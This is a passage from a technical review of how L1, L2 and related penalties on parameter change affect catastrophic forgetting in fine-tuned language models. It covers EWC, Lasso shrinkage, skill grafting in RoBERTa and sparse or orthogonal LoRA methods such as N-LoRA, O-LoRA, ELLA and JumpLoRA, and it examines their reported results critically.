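| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.526 | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.003 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In the first row, the old task depends mainly on the three weights that the new task barely needs. The L1 penalty leaves those three unchanged and does almost as well as EWC without any information about the old task. In the last row, the old task depends on the one weight that changes under the L1 penalty, and the L2 penalty does less damage. The L2 penalty also does less damage when all four weights matter equally. In this example, the L1 penalty does better than the L2 penalty only if the other three weights are more than about 4.3 times as important to the old task as the first.

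An L1 penalty therefore relies on the two tasks depending on different weights. In the first EWC experiments, similar tasks relied on much the same weights, which would be unfavourable for L1. Importance scores may not solve this problem in a large language model either. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Features* that each weight takes part in many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to isolate what one task needs by scoring individual weights.

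The L1 penalty has a different weakness in the two-weight model, where it treats both weights alike. With λ = 0.2, training on task B after task A ends at (0.6, −0.4), which gives an output of 0.6 on A. The point (1, −0.8) has the same total loss and would have kept the output at 1. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, extend the point to training as a whole: the final distance from the anchor doesn't determine how much the loss on the old task has changed.

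### The anchor over many tasks

When there are more than two tasks, the choice of anchor can matter as much as the penalty. Suppose task 1 moved a weight by 0.7 from its pretrained value, and task 2's loss doesn't depend on that weight. If the anchor is the pretrained model, nothing opposes the penalty as it pulls the weight back towards its pretrained value, and given enough training it erases what the model learned on task 1. The weight stays where it is if the anchor is instead the model after task 1.

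The drawback of moving the anchor is that earlier changes no longer add to the loss, so ten tasks could each move the same weight by 0.7 in the same direction. A fixed anchor at the pretrained weights is therefore better suited to protecting pretrained abilities, and a moving anchor to protecting earlier tasks.

With a moving anchor, the L1 penalty can also permanently stop a weight short of its best value. In the four-weight example, the first weight moves by 0.7 when the best change is 1. If the model trains on the same task again, the remaining change of 0.3 equals the threshold, so the weight doesn't move. Under the L2 penalty, the weight's total change is 0.632 after one round, 0.865 after two and 0.950 after three, so it keeps approaching 1.

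Karpel and colleagues analyse a moving L1 anchor for linear classifiers. In their model, all tasks share one set of true weights, most of which are zero, and each task brings a new sample of noisy labels. For a fixed number of tasks, they prove that with a well-chosen L1 penalty, the excess loss falls roughly in proportion to the share of non-zero weights, s (more exactly, to s log(1/s)). In their simulations, the L2 penalty gained almost nothing from sparsity because it spreads each update over many weights.

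The ranking changes as the number of tasks, T, grows. With the best choice of strength, the L2 penalty gives an excess loss that falls in proportion to (log T)/T. With the L1 penalty, the excess loss can't fall faster than 1/(log T)² at any strength. Going from 100 tasks to 1,000 divides the first expression by 6.7 and the second by only 2.25. The dead zone around the anchor is probably part of the reason, because a threshold high enough to exclude noise also excludes small, correct changes.

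Karpel and colleagues propose a different penalty to speed this up:

Σ |wᵢ| / (vᵢ + ε)

Here vᵢ is the size of the weight after the previous task if the new weight has the same sign, and zero otherwise. The constant ε prevents division by zero. If the previous weight was 1 and ε is 1, a positive new weight adds half as much to the penalty as a negative one of the same size. This version penalises the weights themselves, but less where the model already uses them. When few enough weights were non-zero, it learned substantially faster than either the L1 or the L2 penalty on change, but it left some lasting bias over long sequences. The tasks in the theory never conflict, so the theory covers the loss of shared knowledge through noise but not the case where two tasks need different values for the same weight.

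### Shrinkage that accumulates in Lasso regression

Guo and colleagues study another L1 penalty, this one on the weights themselves. Lasso regression adds λ Σ |wᵢ| to the squared error, which selects the inputs that matter by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. When tasks arrive in sequence and the old data is gone, one can replace the old data's loss with a quadratic penalty that is centred on the previous estimate and uses the saved curvature matrix. This replacement is exact for ordinary squared error but fails with Lasso, because the previous estimate has already shrunk and each new task shrinks it again.

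For a single coefficient with true value β, equal task sizes and no noise, the estimate after task t satisfies

|w_t| = (1/t) × max((t − 1)|w_{t−1}| + |β| − tλ, 0)

If β is 1 and λ is 0.1, the estimate is 0.9 after the first task, 0.85 after the second and 0.8 after the third. It reaches zero at the nineteenth task and stays there, although the data from every task indicates a value of 1. Lasso on all the data together would give 0.9 throughout. Statisticians usually lower λ in proportion to 1/√t as data accumulates, but tλ still grows without limit, so the coefficient would still reach zero, though later.

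Guo and colleagues confirmed this with noisy, correlated data. Their simulation had 200 inputs, of which ten mattered, and 30 tasks of 40 examples each. Averaged over 50 runs, the method that reused its shrunken estimate kept non-zero coefficients for only 4.6% of the ten true signals. Its squared error was 10.99, about the same as that of a model that uses none of the inputs. Lasso fitted to all the data kept every signal and had an error of 1.06. When the penalty was a quarter as strong, the reused estimate retained 66% of the size of the true coefficients and its error fell to 2.2.

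To fix this, Guo and colleagues undo the shrinkage before passing the estimate to the next task. In the one-coefficient example, the model predicts with 0.9 but passes on 1. They prove that this exactly reproduces Lasso on the full history, though in general it requires storing the whole curvature matrix. They tried both versions on eight successive periods of weather records, predicting temperature in Los Angeles from air pressure a week earlier. On the held-out winters, the version that passes on the shrunken estimate had a squared error 0.43 higher on average (95% interval 0.06 to 0.86).

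The penalty on change pulls each coefficient towards the anchor rather than towards zero. With a moving anchor, a coefficient that has reached 0.7 adds nothing to the penalty by staying there, so the shrinkage doesn't build up and the coefficient remains 0.3 short instead of falling to zero.

If the anchor is always the pretrained model, though, the L1 penalty is a Lasso penalty on each weight's change from its pretrained value. Adding it to EWC centred on the weights after the previous task would recreate Guo and colleagues' problem, because each task would shrink the earlier tasks' changes a little further towards zero.

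### Locating a skill in RoBERTa

The L1 penalty's main early use in language models was to concentrate the effect of fine-tuning in a few weights, not to prevent forgetting. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) investigated where in a model the ability to do a new task resides. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model of about 100 million weights similar to BERT, on 13 tasks one at a time. They then copied the fine-tuned values of only a small set of weights into the pretrained model, a method they call grafting.

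To choose the weights, they began with those that had changed most, then adjusted the selection by gradient descent so that the grafted model did well on the task. Fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, were enough to recover at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. On AG News, for example, the fine-tuned model was 92.7% accurate and the graft 91.1%. Choosing the same number of weights by size of change alone worked much less well. The size of a change is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a task needs it, so a method that keeps only the largest changes may discard important ones.

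These results came from ordinary stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW on two of the tasks, SST-2 and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question), no such small graft worked. Adding an L1 penalty of strength 0.001 on the change from the pretrained weights made small grafts work again. A likely explanation is that AdamW takes steps of similar size on all weights and so spreads the solution over many small changes, which the L1 penalty discourages. However, small grafts worked without the penalty in a model trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once.

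Panigrahi and colleagues tested forgetting by training RoBERTa on QNLI, AG News and SST-2 in turn, with 4,096 examples per label.

| Method | QNLI (%) | AG News (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Grafting | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

Sequential fine-tuning lost 20.5 points on QNLI, more than half of the model's margin over guessing, while grafting lost 1.5. The experiment used stochastic gradient descent without an L1 penalty, so the last row is not evidence that the penalty works.

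Grafting protected earlier tasks by dividing up the weights. Panigrahi and colleagues first fine-tuned a separate model on each task to find its set of weights. They then trained on the tasks in sequence, changing only the weights in each task's set that no earlier task had used. To test a task, they rebuilt the model from the pretrained weights, the task's own set and the sets of the tasks before it. Later training can't change any of these, so accuracy on a task can't fall after the model has learned it. The 1.5 points lost on QNLI come from training so few weights, not from forgetting. The method also requires each text to be labelled with its task, which makes this a task-incremental test.

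The experiment does suggest how an L1 penalty might help. If the penalty confined each task's changes to a few thousand weights out of 100 million, two tasks would rarely change the same weight by chance. Two random sets of 5,000 weights would have an average of 0.25 weights in common. The sets in the experiment were not random, since most of the selected weights were in particular components, such as the first layer of each feed-forward block. When the model trained on eight tasks together, the sets still had little overlap, but similar tasks shared more weights than dissimilar ones.

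### The L1 penalty as a baseline in larger models

Later studies did use the penalty against forgetting, usually as a baseline for another method. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Speciality and Versatility*, fine-tuned Chinese-language models of 7, 13 and 33 billion weights on one task at a time. They scored each model on that task and on a mixture of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. These are the results for the 13-billion-weight model on two of the four tasks, with scores from 0 to 1.

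| Training | Finance: task | Finance: general | Mathematics: task | Mathematics: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.520 | 0.076 | 0.520 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.476 | 0.401 | 0.140 | 0.451 |
| With L1 penalty | 0.429 | 0.470 | 0.092 | 0.481 |
| With L2 penalty | 0.437 | 0.440 | 0.108 | 0.473 |

On finance, the L1 penalty kept about half of the improvement on the task and allowed 42% of the general loss, while the L2 penalty kept 60% of the improvement and allowed 67% of the loss. Neither is clearly better, because L1 reduced both the improvement and the loss more than L2 did. L1 did worse on mathematics, where the model kept only a quarter of its improvement, or four more right answers out of 250 than before training, and still had 56% of the general loss.

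Zhang and colleagues rank the methods by the sum of the two scores. By that measure, L1 beat L2 in 11 of 16 comparisons, which include two sizes of another model, BLOOMZ. In mathematics, however, L1 scored below full fine-tuning with no protection in all five models. The ranking arbitrarily gives a point on the task the same value as a point of general ability.

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, tested the penalty on eight tasks. They used AdamW, with the pretrained model as the anchor and a penalty strength of one millionth. The penalty sums over every weight, so even this small strength can add substantially to the loss. If each of eight billion weights changed by 0.0001, which Huang and colleagues give as the typical size, the penalty would add 0.8. Panigrahi and colleagues' strength of 0.001 would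 add the same amount to RoBERTa's loss at an average change of only 0.000008, so a penalty strength doesn't transfer from one model size to another.

The table shows their results for Llama3-8B. General ability is the average score on tests of English and Chinese exam knowledge, school mathematics and programming. The average in the MetaMathQA row excludes the mathematics test. Task scores use each task's usual measure, which is not always accuracy.

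| Task | General ability (%): before | Full | L1 | LoRA | Task score (%): before | Full | L1 | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 62.0 | 14.0 | 56.2 | 62.0 | 81.9 | 89.0 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| MRPC | 62.0 | 12.7 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 68.6 | 88.7 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| WikiQA | 62.0 | 12.4 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 96.6 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Winogrande | 62.0 | 17.1 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 51.9 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 81.0 |
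| SQuAD | 62.0 | 15.6 | 53.8 | 59.5 | 37.1 | 64.6 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| MedQA | 62.0 | 45.0 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 55.2 | 63.6 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| MetaMathQA | 56.3 | 31.3 | 51.0 | 56.1 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| QASC | 62.0 | 24.7 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 86.4 | 80.2 | 85.6 |

Full fine-tuning severely damaged the model's general ability. After training on RTE, MRPC or WikiQA, it averaged barely above 12.5% across four tests. A model would get 12.5% by guessing on the two tests that have four options per question and getting every question wrong on the other two.

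Averaged over the eight tasks, the L1 penalty prevented 88% of the loss of general ability and kept 66% of the improvement on the task. On RTE it kept only a third of the improvement, and on MetaMathQA the model ended slightly worse at the task than before training. LoRA scored higher than L1 on both measures for every task except MedQA, where L1 kept more general ability but learned less. Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern, including the exception on MedQA.

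LoRA's lead may partly reflect the choice of L1 strength. Huang and colleagues used one strength for all eight tasks and both models, so their results don't show whether another would have matched LoRA. A weaker penalty would have allowed more learning but also more forgetting.

Both studies measure the loss of pretrained ability after training on one task. Zhang and colleagues say they deliberately chose this over a sequence of tasks. Their results are evidence that an L1 penalty preserves general skills by limiting change from the pretrained model. They don't show that the penalty preserves accuracy on a task learned through earlier fine-tuning, which would require penalising change from the fine-tuned weights instead of the pretrained ones.

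Papers also disagree about where the penalty came from. Huang and colleagues credit Kirkpatrick and colleagues' paper introducing EWC, but the penalty in that paper is quadratic. Zhang and colleagues credit Panigrahi and colleagues, who did use an L1 penalty on parameter change, but their purpose was to make small grafts possible under AdamW.

### Removing changes after training

Huang and colleagues' own method, forgetting-aware pruning, makes the change sparse without a penalty. They fine-tune the model normally, then return 90% of the weights to their pretrained values. The other 10% keep their full change, whereas soft-thresholding would have shrunk them too. In the four-weight example, keeping only the largest change at full size raises the new task's loss by 0.026, compared with 0.071 for the L1 penalty. But it roughly doubles the damage to the old task, because the squared change is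 1 instead of 0.49.

To choose which changes to keep, they give each one a score:

score = |ΔW| − average(|W|) × |ΔW| / |W|

where W is the pretrained weight, ΔW is its change and the average covers the whole matrix. This equals |ΔW| × (1 − average(|W|)/|W|), so the score is positive only for weights that were larger than average before fine-tuning. With an average of 1, a change of 0.2 scores 0.1 on a weight of size 2 and −0.2 on a weight of size 0.5. The idea is that a change that is large relative to the original weight is more likely to disrupt what the model already knew.

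After Llama3-8B trained on RTE, this selection left general ability at 62.4% and task accuracy at 89.7%. Keeping the largest 10% of changes instead left them at 46.5% and 90.1%. Both versions changed the same number of weights, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the difference in forgetting. However, Huang and colleagues report two very different figures for general ability after WikiQA, 12.9% and 62.1%, for what appears to be the same test of keeping the largest changes, which makes the comparison less reliable.

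In two further short sequences, Llama3-8B learned RTE and then one other task. It scored 89.0% on RTE just after learning it. After further training on WikiQA, its RTE score fell to 65.2% without pruning and 87.8% with it. When the second task was Winogrande, the RTE score fell to 71.6% without pruning and 88.2% with it. In both sequences, pruning lowered the score on the second task by less than one point. Neither sequence was tested with an L1 penalty for comparison.

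## L1 penalties on low-rank updates, 2023 to 2026

The tests of the L1 penalty on whole models measured how much pretrained ability the models kept after training on one task. In 2024, Yang and colleagues introduced N-LoRA, which uses the penalty in training on sequences of text-classification tasks. It learns a separate low-rank update for each task and penalises these updates instead of all the weights.

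### A fresh update for each task

On a sequence of tasks, one way to use LoRA is to keep training the same pair of thin matrices, B and A. Another is to start a new pair for each task and freeze the earlier ones, so that after t tasks the layer computes with

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₜAₜ

Once a pair of low-rank matrices has been trained, the training program can add their product to the weight matrix W and discard the pair. Merging keeps the model at its original size and does not change its outputs.

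Freezing the old pairs doesn't protect the old tasks by itself, because every text passes through the whole sum. A news item, for example, also goes through the update that the model learned from reviews. Even so, Wang and colleagues report much higher final averages in T5-large for fresh pairs without a penalty (66.4% on four tasks and 61.2% on fifteen) than for one pair trained on every task in turn (43.7% and 1.6%). A likely reason is that changes to B in a continuing pair act through the A that the previous task trained, and so alter the model's response to the same few combinations of features. But in their instruction-trained LLaMA-7B, fresh pairs scored 33.1% on one four-task order, compared with 46.7% for a single continuing pair.

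### Updates at right angles

Wang and colleagues' own method, O-LoRA (orthogonal low-rank adaptation), adds a penalty on overlap between the new pair and the old ones. With BA as the product, the loss for task t is

L = Lₜ + λ Σ ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖², summed over the earlier tasks i

where Lₜ is the task's own loss and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. Each column of B is a direction in which the update can push the layer's output. At rank 8, BᵢᵀBₜ contains the 64 dot products between old and new columns, and all of them are zero when the two sets are at right angles.

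The idea comes from orthogonal gradient descent, which keeps each new step orthogonal to the gradients of old tasks but must store those gradients. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the old LoRA matrices can replace them. The method must therefore keep every Bᵢ, even after merging. Layer outputs in T5-large have 1,024 dimensions, so at most 128 rank-8 updates can be mutually orthogonal.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which uses O-LoRA to teach a model one fact at a time, penalises overlap between the A matrices instead. A determines which features of a text the update responds to. If the new A gives zero on every text from an old task, the new update does not change the layer's output on those texts. Making the B matrices orthogonal does not guarantee this, because the new update can still change the layer's output on old texts, though only in a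 direction that the old update did not use.

O-LoRA limited the loss of general knowledge in the instruction-trained LLaMA-7B. The model's MMLU score fell from 37.5% to 33.6% with O-LoRA, and to 28.6% with fresh pairs of low-rank matrices trained without the penalty.

### An L1 penalty on the product

Yang and colleagues argue that updates at right angles can still collide, meaning that two tasks both change the same position in a weight matrix. N-LoRA tries to make collisions rare by making each update sparse:

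L = Lₜ + λ Σ |(BₜAₜ)[a,b]|, summed over all rows a and columns b

If each task changes a random share s of the positions, two tasks overlap in a share s² of them. The overlap is 1% of positions when each task changes 10%, and 0.01% when each changes 1%.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the current W. Start a new pair, with random numbers in A and zeros in B.
2. For each batch, compute the task's loss with W + BA.
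3. Multiply out BA, add up the absolute values of its entries, and add λ times this sum to the loss.
4. Change A and B by a gradient step.
5. After the last batch, add BA to W, discard the pair and go on to the next task.

The weight matrix W already contains the updates from earlier tasks, so the L1 penalty applies to parameter change measured from the weights left by the previous task. Unlike O-LoRA, this method needs no record of earlier tasks.

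Training can't soft-threshold individual entries of BA as it can individual weights, because each entry of B affects a whole row of the product and each entry of A a whole column. If S is the matrix of signs of BA's entries, the L1 penalty adds λSAᵀ to the gradient for B and λBᵀS to the gradient for A. Low rank also restricts which patterns of non-zero entries are possible. At rank 1, if B has three non-zero entries and A has four, the update changes exactly the 12 weights where those rows and columns cross. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that exact zeros are unlikely in BA.

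### Results on T5-large and LLaMA-7B

The table shows the final average accuracy of T5-large, with each score averaged over three task orders.

| Method | Four tasks (%) | Fifteen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One continuing pair | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| Fresh pairs, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| N-LoRA | 78.8 | 72.4 |
| O-LoRA and N-LoRA penalties together | 79.5 | 71.4 |

On LLaMA-7B, N-LoRA averaged 77.6% over the four tasks and O-LoRA averaged 76.1%. On T5-large, N-LoRA's lead is larger than the variation between runs, at least when there are few tasks. Over five runs of the first task order, N-LoRA averaged 79.1% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and O-LoRA averaged 75.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On the fifteen tasks, adding O-LoRA's penalty to N-LoRA's lowered the average by a point.

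It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the L1 penalty, because N-LoRA's 12-point lead over fresh pairs without a penalty on four tasks may be partly due to longer training. The scores for the unpenalised pairs come from Wang and colleagues, who trained for one pass over each dataset in batches of 64. Yang and colleagues trained N-LoRA for ten passes in batches of 32. They describe the O-LoRA scores as their own, but all six T5-large scores match Wang and colleagues' to the decimal.

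Averaged over the two tests, forgetting was 2.37% with N-LoRA and 4.20% with O-LoRA. Average accuracy is roughly learning accuracy minus the forgetting on all but the last task, so N-LoRA's lower forgetting accounts for about 1.5 points of its 2.9-point average lead. The rest must come from learning the tasks better in the first place, which its ten passes over the training data could explain.

Yang and colleagues' ablation, which removed or changed the penalty, gives better evidence that the penalty itself matters. Without it, T5-large forgot severely. Penalising only A, only B, or both matrices separately reduced forgetting, but much less than penalising their product. Yang and colleagues suggest that separate penalties interfere with the gradients.

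A simpler possible reason is that the same λ penalises small updates far more, and large ones less, when it is applied to A and B separately than when it is applied to their product, as in N-LoRA. At rank 1, the L1 norm of the product is the L1 norm of B times the L1 norm of A. Training can enlarge one matrix and shrink the other without changing the product, so the separate penalties can total as little as 2λ times the square root of the product's L1 norm. For a product with an L1 norm of 0.01, that minimum is 0.2λ, compared with 0.01λ for N-LoRA's penalty. For a norm of 100, it is 20λ, compared with 100λ. A fair comparison would tune λ separately for each version.

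### Updates that share no positions can still interfere

Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why avoiding collisions should work. It states that if two updates share no non-zero positions, the matrix product ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ is zero, so the updates are also orthogonal in that sense. The theorem is false. Take

ΔW₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and ΔW₂ = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

The first update changes only the top left position and the second only the top right, but ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], which is not zero. The proof fails where it multiplies an entry in one column of ΔW₁ by an entry in a different column of ΔW₂, because those are different positions and both entries can be non-zero. The absence of collisions guarantees only that the elementwise products of the two updates add up to zero.

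The error has practical consequences. Suppose a text from the first task has features (1, 1). The first update adds 1 to the layer's first output. The second update shares no position with the first, but it adds another 1 to the same output. The old text therefore gets a different result.

Even a zero matrix product would not prevent this kind of interference. If the second update were [[0, 0], [1, 0]] instead, the product would be zero, but the second output for the same text would still increase by 1. An update leaves a layer's output on the old texts unchanged only if it maps their features to zero. That depends on the texts as well as on the two updates, and neither N-LoRA nor O-LoRA measures it.

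### Sparse updates or small ones

Yang and colleagues also report that N-LoRA uses far fewer dimensions than O-LoRA, based on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions). For the first task, the updates in T5-large had an average nuclear norm of 6.80 with O-LoRA and 0.14 with N-LoRA. Yang and colleagues interpret these values as the number of subspaces each update occupies, out of a possible eight.

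Rank counts dimensions, so any non-zero matrix has a rank of at least 1. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so it also depends on their size. A matrix with eight singular values of 0.01, for example, has a rank of 8 but a nuclear norm of 0.08. N-LoRA's nuclear norm of 0.14 therefore shows that its updates were small. Small updates are expected at λ = 0.4, because absolute changes totalling 2.5 across all entries of all updates add 1 to the loss.

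Small updates also look less entangled on most of the measures that Yang and colleagues use. One measure multiplies the last update by each earlier one and adds up the sizes of the products. In the first four-task order it was 55.42 for O-LoRA and 0.13 for N-LoRA, about 430 times lower. But if every update kept its shape and shrank by the factor of 49 suggested by the nuclear norms, the measure would fall by a factor of 49², or about 2,400. Size alone could therefore account for the whole difference. The collision rate has a similar problem. Exact zeros are rare, so entries near zero have to be counted as zero, and with a fixed cut-off a smaller update has fewer collisions.

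Cao and Wu (2025), in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, multiplied each weight's squared change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. In the first task order, the total was 0.12 for O-LoRA and 0.00000000007 for N-LoRA. The total grows with the square of the update, so a value near zero can mean that N-LoRA avoids important weights or that it barely changes any. Cao and Wu's own method had the highest total of the three, 1.04, and also the highest accuracy, so a low total isn't necessary for good results.

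One of Yang and colleagues' measures does not depend on the magnitude of the update. It divides the update's L1 norm by its L2 norm and by the square root of the number of entries. The result is 1 if all entries are equally large, and √s if a share s of them are equally large and the others are zero. On the fifteen tasks, a single continuing pair scored 0.682 and N-LoRA scored 0.008, about 85 times lower. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix would score 0.008 if fewer than 70 of its entries were equally large and the others were zero. N-LoRA's updates were therefore sparse as well as small, and the experiments do not show which of these properties reduced forgetting.

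Controls that hold update size constant could separate the effect of smaller updates from that of fewer collisions. One would train dense updates with an L2 penalty on BA, strong enough to match the L2 norm of each N-LoRA update. If the model forgot as little as with N-LoRA and was as accurate on new tasks, sparsity would be unnecessary. Another would keep the updates as sparse and as small as N-LoRA's but make every task use the same positions. If the model then forgot much more, collisions would matter.

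The overlap measure in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* would suit such a control. It replaces each A with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, which removes any effect of size. It then sums the squared dot products between the two sets of vectors and divides by the smaller rank. The result is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an average overlap of 16/4,096, or about 0.004, so unrelated updates are almost at right angles even without a penalty. The same experiment includes a run identical to O-LoRA except that λ is zero, so any difference in forgetting must come from the penalty.

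### Choosing λ without the later tasks

In their T5-large experiments with N-LoRA, Yang and colleagues set the penalty strength, λ, to 0.4 for all three four-task orders. For fifteen tasks, λ varied with the order. They used 0.4 for eight tasks and 1.2 for the other seven in the first order, 0.55 in the second, and 1.8 in the third. The learning rate also differed between these orders.

All three long orders contain the same fifteen datasets, but λ for MNLI, for example, was 0.4, 0.55 or 1.8 depending on the order, so MNLI's own data cannot explain the difference. This suggests that someone chose the values by comparing results on whole sequences. In real use, the later tasks don't exist yet when a model trains on the first one. Tuning λ on the first task's validation data would also lead to a weak penalty, because any benefit of a strong one appears only when later tasks arrive.

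There are several ways to choose λ without looking ahead:

- Fix it in advance on separate data. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* tried several values on five calibration facts and chose 0.005, which reduced overlap without lowering accuracy. For N-LoRA, one could carry the 0.4 from the four-task orders over to the fifteen tasks.
- Choose the strongest penalty that costs no more than a set amount of accuracy on the current task, such as one point.
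- Keep a few validation examples from each old task and maximise average accuracy on the tasks so far. Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues (2026), in *JumpLoRA*, did this for a related penalty, with strengths from 1 to 100,000. It requires saving some old data, which penalties are supposed to make unnecessary.

N-LoRA's fifteen-task score of 72.4% is therefore what the method can reach with well-chosen penalty strengths, and the score might be lower if the tasks became available only one at a time. Wang and colleagues also varied O-LoRA's strengths between tasks. They set λ to 0.5 for most tasks, but to 5 for the last four tasks of one long order and 0.02 for one task in another, and they varied a second strength that does not appear in their published loss. On the four-task orders, each method used one value throughout, and N-LoRA still led by three points.

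### Penalising change where earlier tasks changed most

The L1 penalty treats a position that earlier tasks relied on no differently from one they never touched. Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELLA*, use the record of past changes to tell them apart. They add up all earlier updates, E = ΔW₁ + … + ΔWₜ₋₁, and penalise the new update by

λ Σ (ΔWₜ[a,b] × E[a,b])²

If training without the penalty would change a position by G, the best change with the penalty is approximately G/(1 + λE²), where E is how far earlier tasks moved that position. On the four tasks, λ was 30,000. A position that earlier tasks had moved by 0.01 would then change by only a quarter of G, while one they had moved by 0.001 would change by 97% of G.

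This is the elastic weight consolidation formula with the squared past change in place of the Fisher information. It needs no old data and no extra pass to compute importance. But Panigrahi and colleagues' grafting experiments showed that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much a task depends on it. Past changes can also cancel, so if one task raised a weight by 0.01 and another lowered it by the same amount, E is zero and the penalty does not constrain that weight.

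With T5-large, ELLA reached 79.9% on four tasks and 73.6% on fifteen. Joint training had already reached 80.0% on the four, so that test is of little use for comparing newer methods. ELLA's result also depends partly on the rank of the updates. It averaged 75.4% at rank 4, 79.9% at rank 8 and 77.1% at rank 16.

Later measurements of the same methods on T5-large differ by several points, as the table shows.

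| Method | Measured by | Four tasks (%) | Fifteen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs, no penalty | Wang and colleagues | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| | Das Biswas and colleagues | 63.6 | 60.5 |
| | Dragomir and colleagues | 62.6 | 55.9 |
| O-LoRA | Wang and colleagues | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| | Das Biswas and colleagues | 71.6 | 65.3 |
| N-LoRA | Yang and colleagues | 78.8 | 72.4 |
| ELLA | Das Biswas and colleagues | 79.9 | 73.6 |
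| | Dragomir and colleagues | 78.2 | 71.6 |

Each method scores highest when the people who proposed it run it. ELLA leads N-LoRA by about one point on each test, but its score dropped by more than that when Dragomir and colleagues ran it.

On newer models, O-LoRA's advantage over training without a penalty largely disappears. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, Das Biswas and colleagues found that a single pair of low-rank matrices, trained on each task in turn without a penalty, averaged 74.9% on the four tasks, compared with 69.5% for O-LoRA and 77.6% for ELLA. On fifteen tasks, the scores were 65.9%, 66.8% and 74.2%, respectively.

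*Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (Siddika, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) compared O-LoRA with one continuing pair on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that mixes classification with reasoning, summarising and writing code. O-LoRA scored 45.1% against the continuing pair's 45.7% on Qwen3-4B, 40.3% against 42.0% on LLaMA-2-7B, and 49.5% against 46.9% on LLaMA-3-8B. None of these differences is reliable, because each method had only two runs and standard deviations reached 3.3 points. Neither comparison included N-LoRA, so its results on T5-large and the original LLaMA-7B may not carry over to newer models either.

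### Sparsity without shrinkage

JumpLoRA makes updates sparse by setting small entries to zero and leaving the others at full size, whereas an L1 penalty does so by shrinking the entries. JumpLoRA therefore comes close to the missing control, which would test sparsity without shrinkage. For each task, Dragomir and colleagues train a new pair of low-rank matrices, B and A, together with a threshold τ, and the model keeps only the entries of BA whose absolute value is larger than τ.

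The threshold τ can't operate from the start, because B begins at zero and every entry of the update would fall below it, so the update is dense for the first fifth of training. The program then sets τ so that the number of entries kept equals the number of trained values in A and B. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 at rank 8, that is 16,384 entries, or 1.6%. From then until four fifths of the way through training, the layer uses a blend of the dense and thresholded updates that shifts steadily towards the thresholded one. Moving τ slightly usually changes nothing, so it has no ordinary gradient, and the program substitutes an artificial one based on the entries closest to τ.

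After training on the fifteen tasks, 87.6% of the entries in the updates to the model's middle layer were exactly zero. The sets of positions changed by two tasks had an average overlap of 0.065 (the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in either). Random sets of the same size would overlap by about 0.066, so the low overlap came from sparsity alone, and training did not steer the tasks towards separate positions.

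The table shows how this affected accuracy and backward transfer. Dragomir and colleagues divide backward transfer by the number of tasks, T, instead of T − 1, so the four-task values are three quarters of what the usual formula would give.

| Method | Four tasks: accuracy (%) | Backward transfer | Fifteen tasks: accuracy (%) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pairs, no penalty | 62.6 | −22.9 | 55.9 | −22.1 |
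| JumpLoRA | 71.6 | −11.9 | 63.8 | −15.5 |
| ELLA | 78.2 | −0.5 | 71.6 | −4.8 |
| JumpLoRA with ELLA | 78.9 | −1.9 | 72.7 | −4.5 |

JumpLoRA's updates were sparse and barely overlapped, but they still lost a lot of accuracy on old tasks. ELLA's updates, which are dense and overlap almost everywhere, lost far less. This is strong evidence that avoiding collisions between updates is not enough to prevent forgetting. It also suggests that much of N-LoRA's benefit comes from shrinking the updates, although JumpLoRA's updates were not nearly as sparse as N-LoRA's and the two methods have not been tested in the same experiment.

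Adding ELLA's penalty to JumpLoRA raised sparsity to 94.9% and cut the overlap to 0.012, less than half that expected between random sets of the same size. Accuracy was only about one point higher than with ELLA alone.

### Scaling weights instead of adding to them

Cao and Wu changed the form of the update in O-LoRA. Their method, OLieRA, multiplies each weight by the exponential of the matching entry in BA. (The name refers to Lie groups, the branch of mathematics that describes smooth transformations of this kind.) For small updates this is nearly

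W + W ⊙ BA

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each weight therefore changes in proportion to its own size, and weights near zero hardly move. Huang and colleagues' pruning method for whole models has a similar preference, since it favours changes to weights that were large before training.

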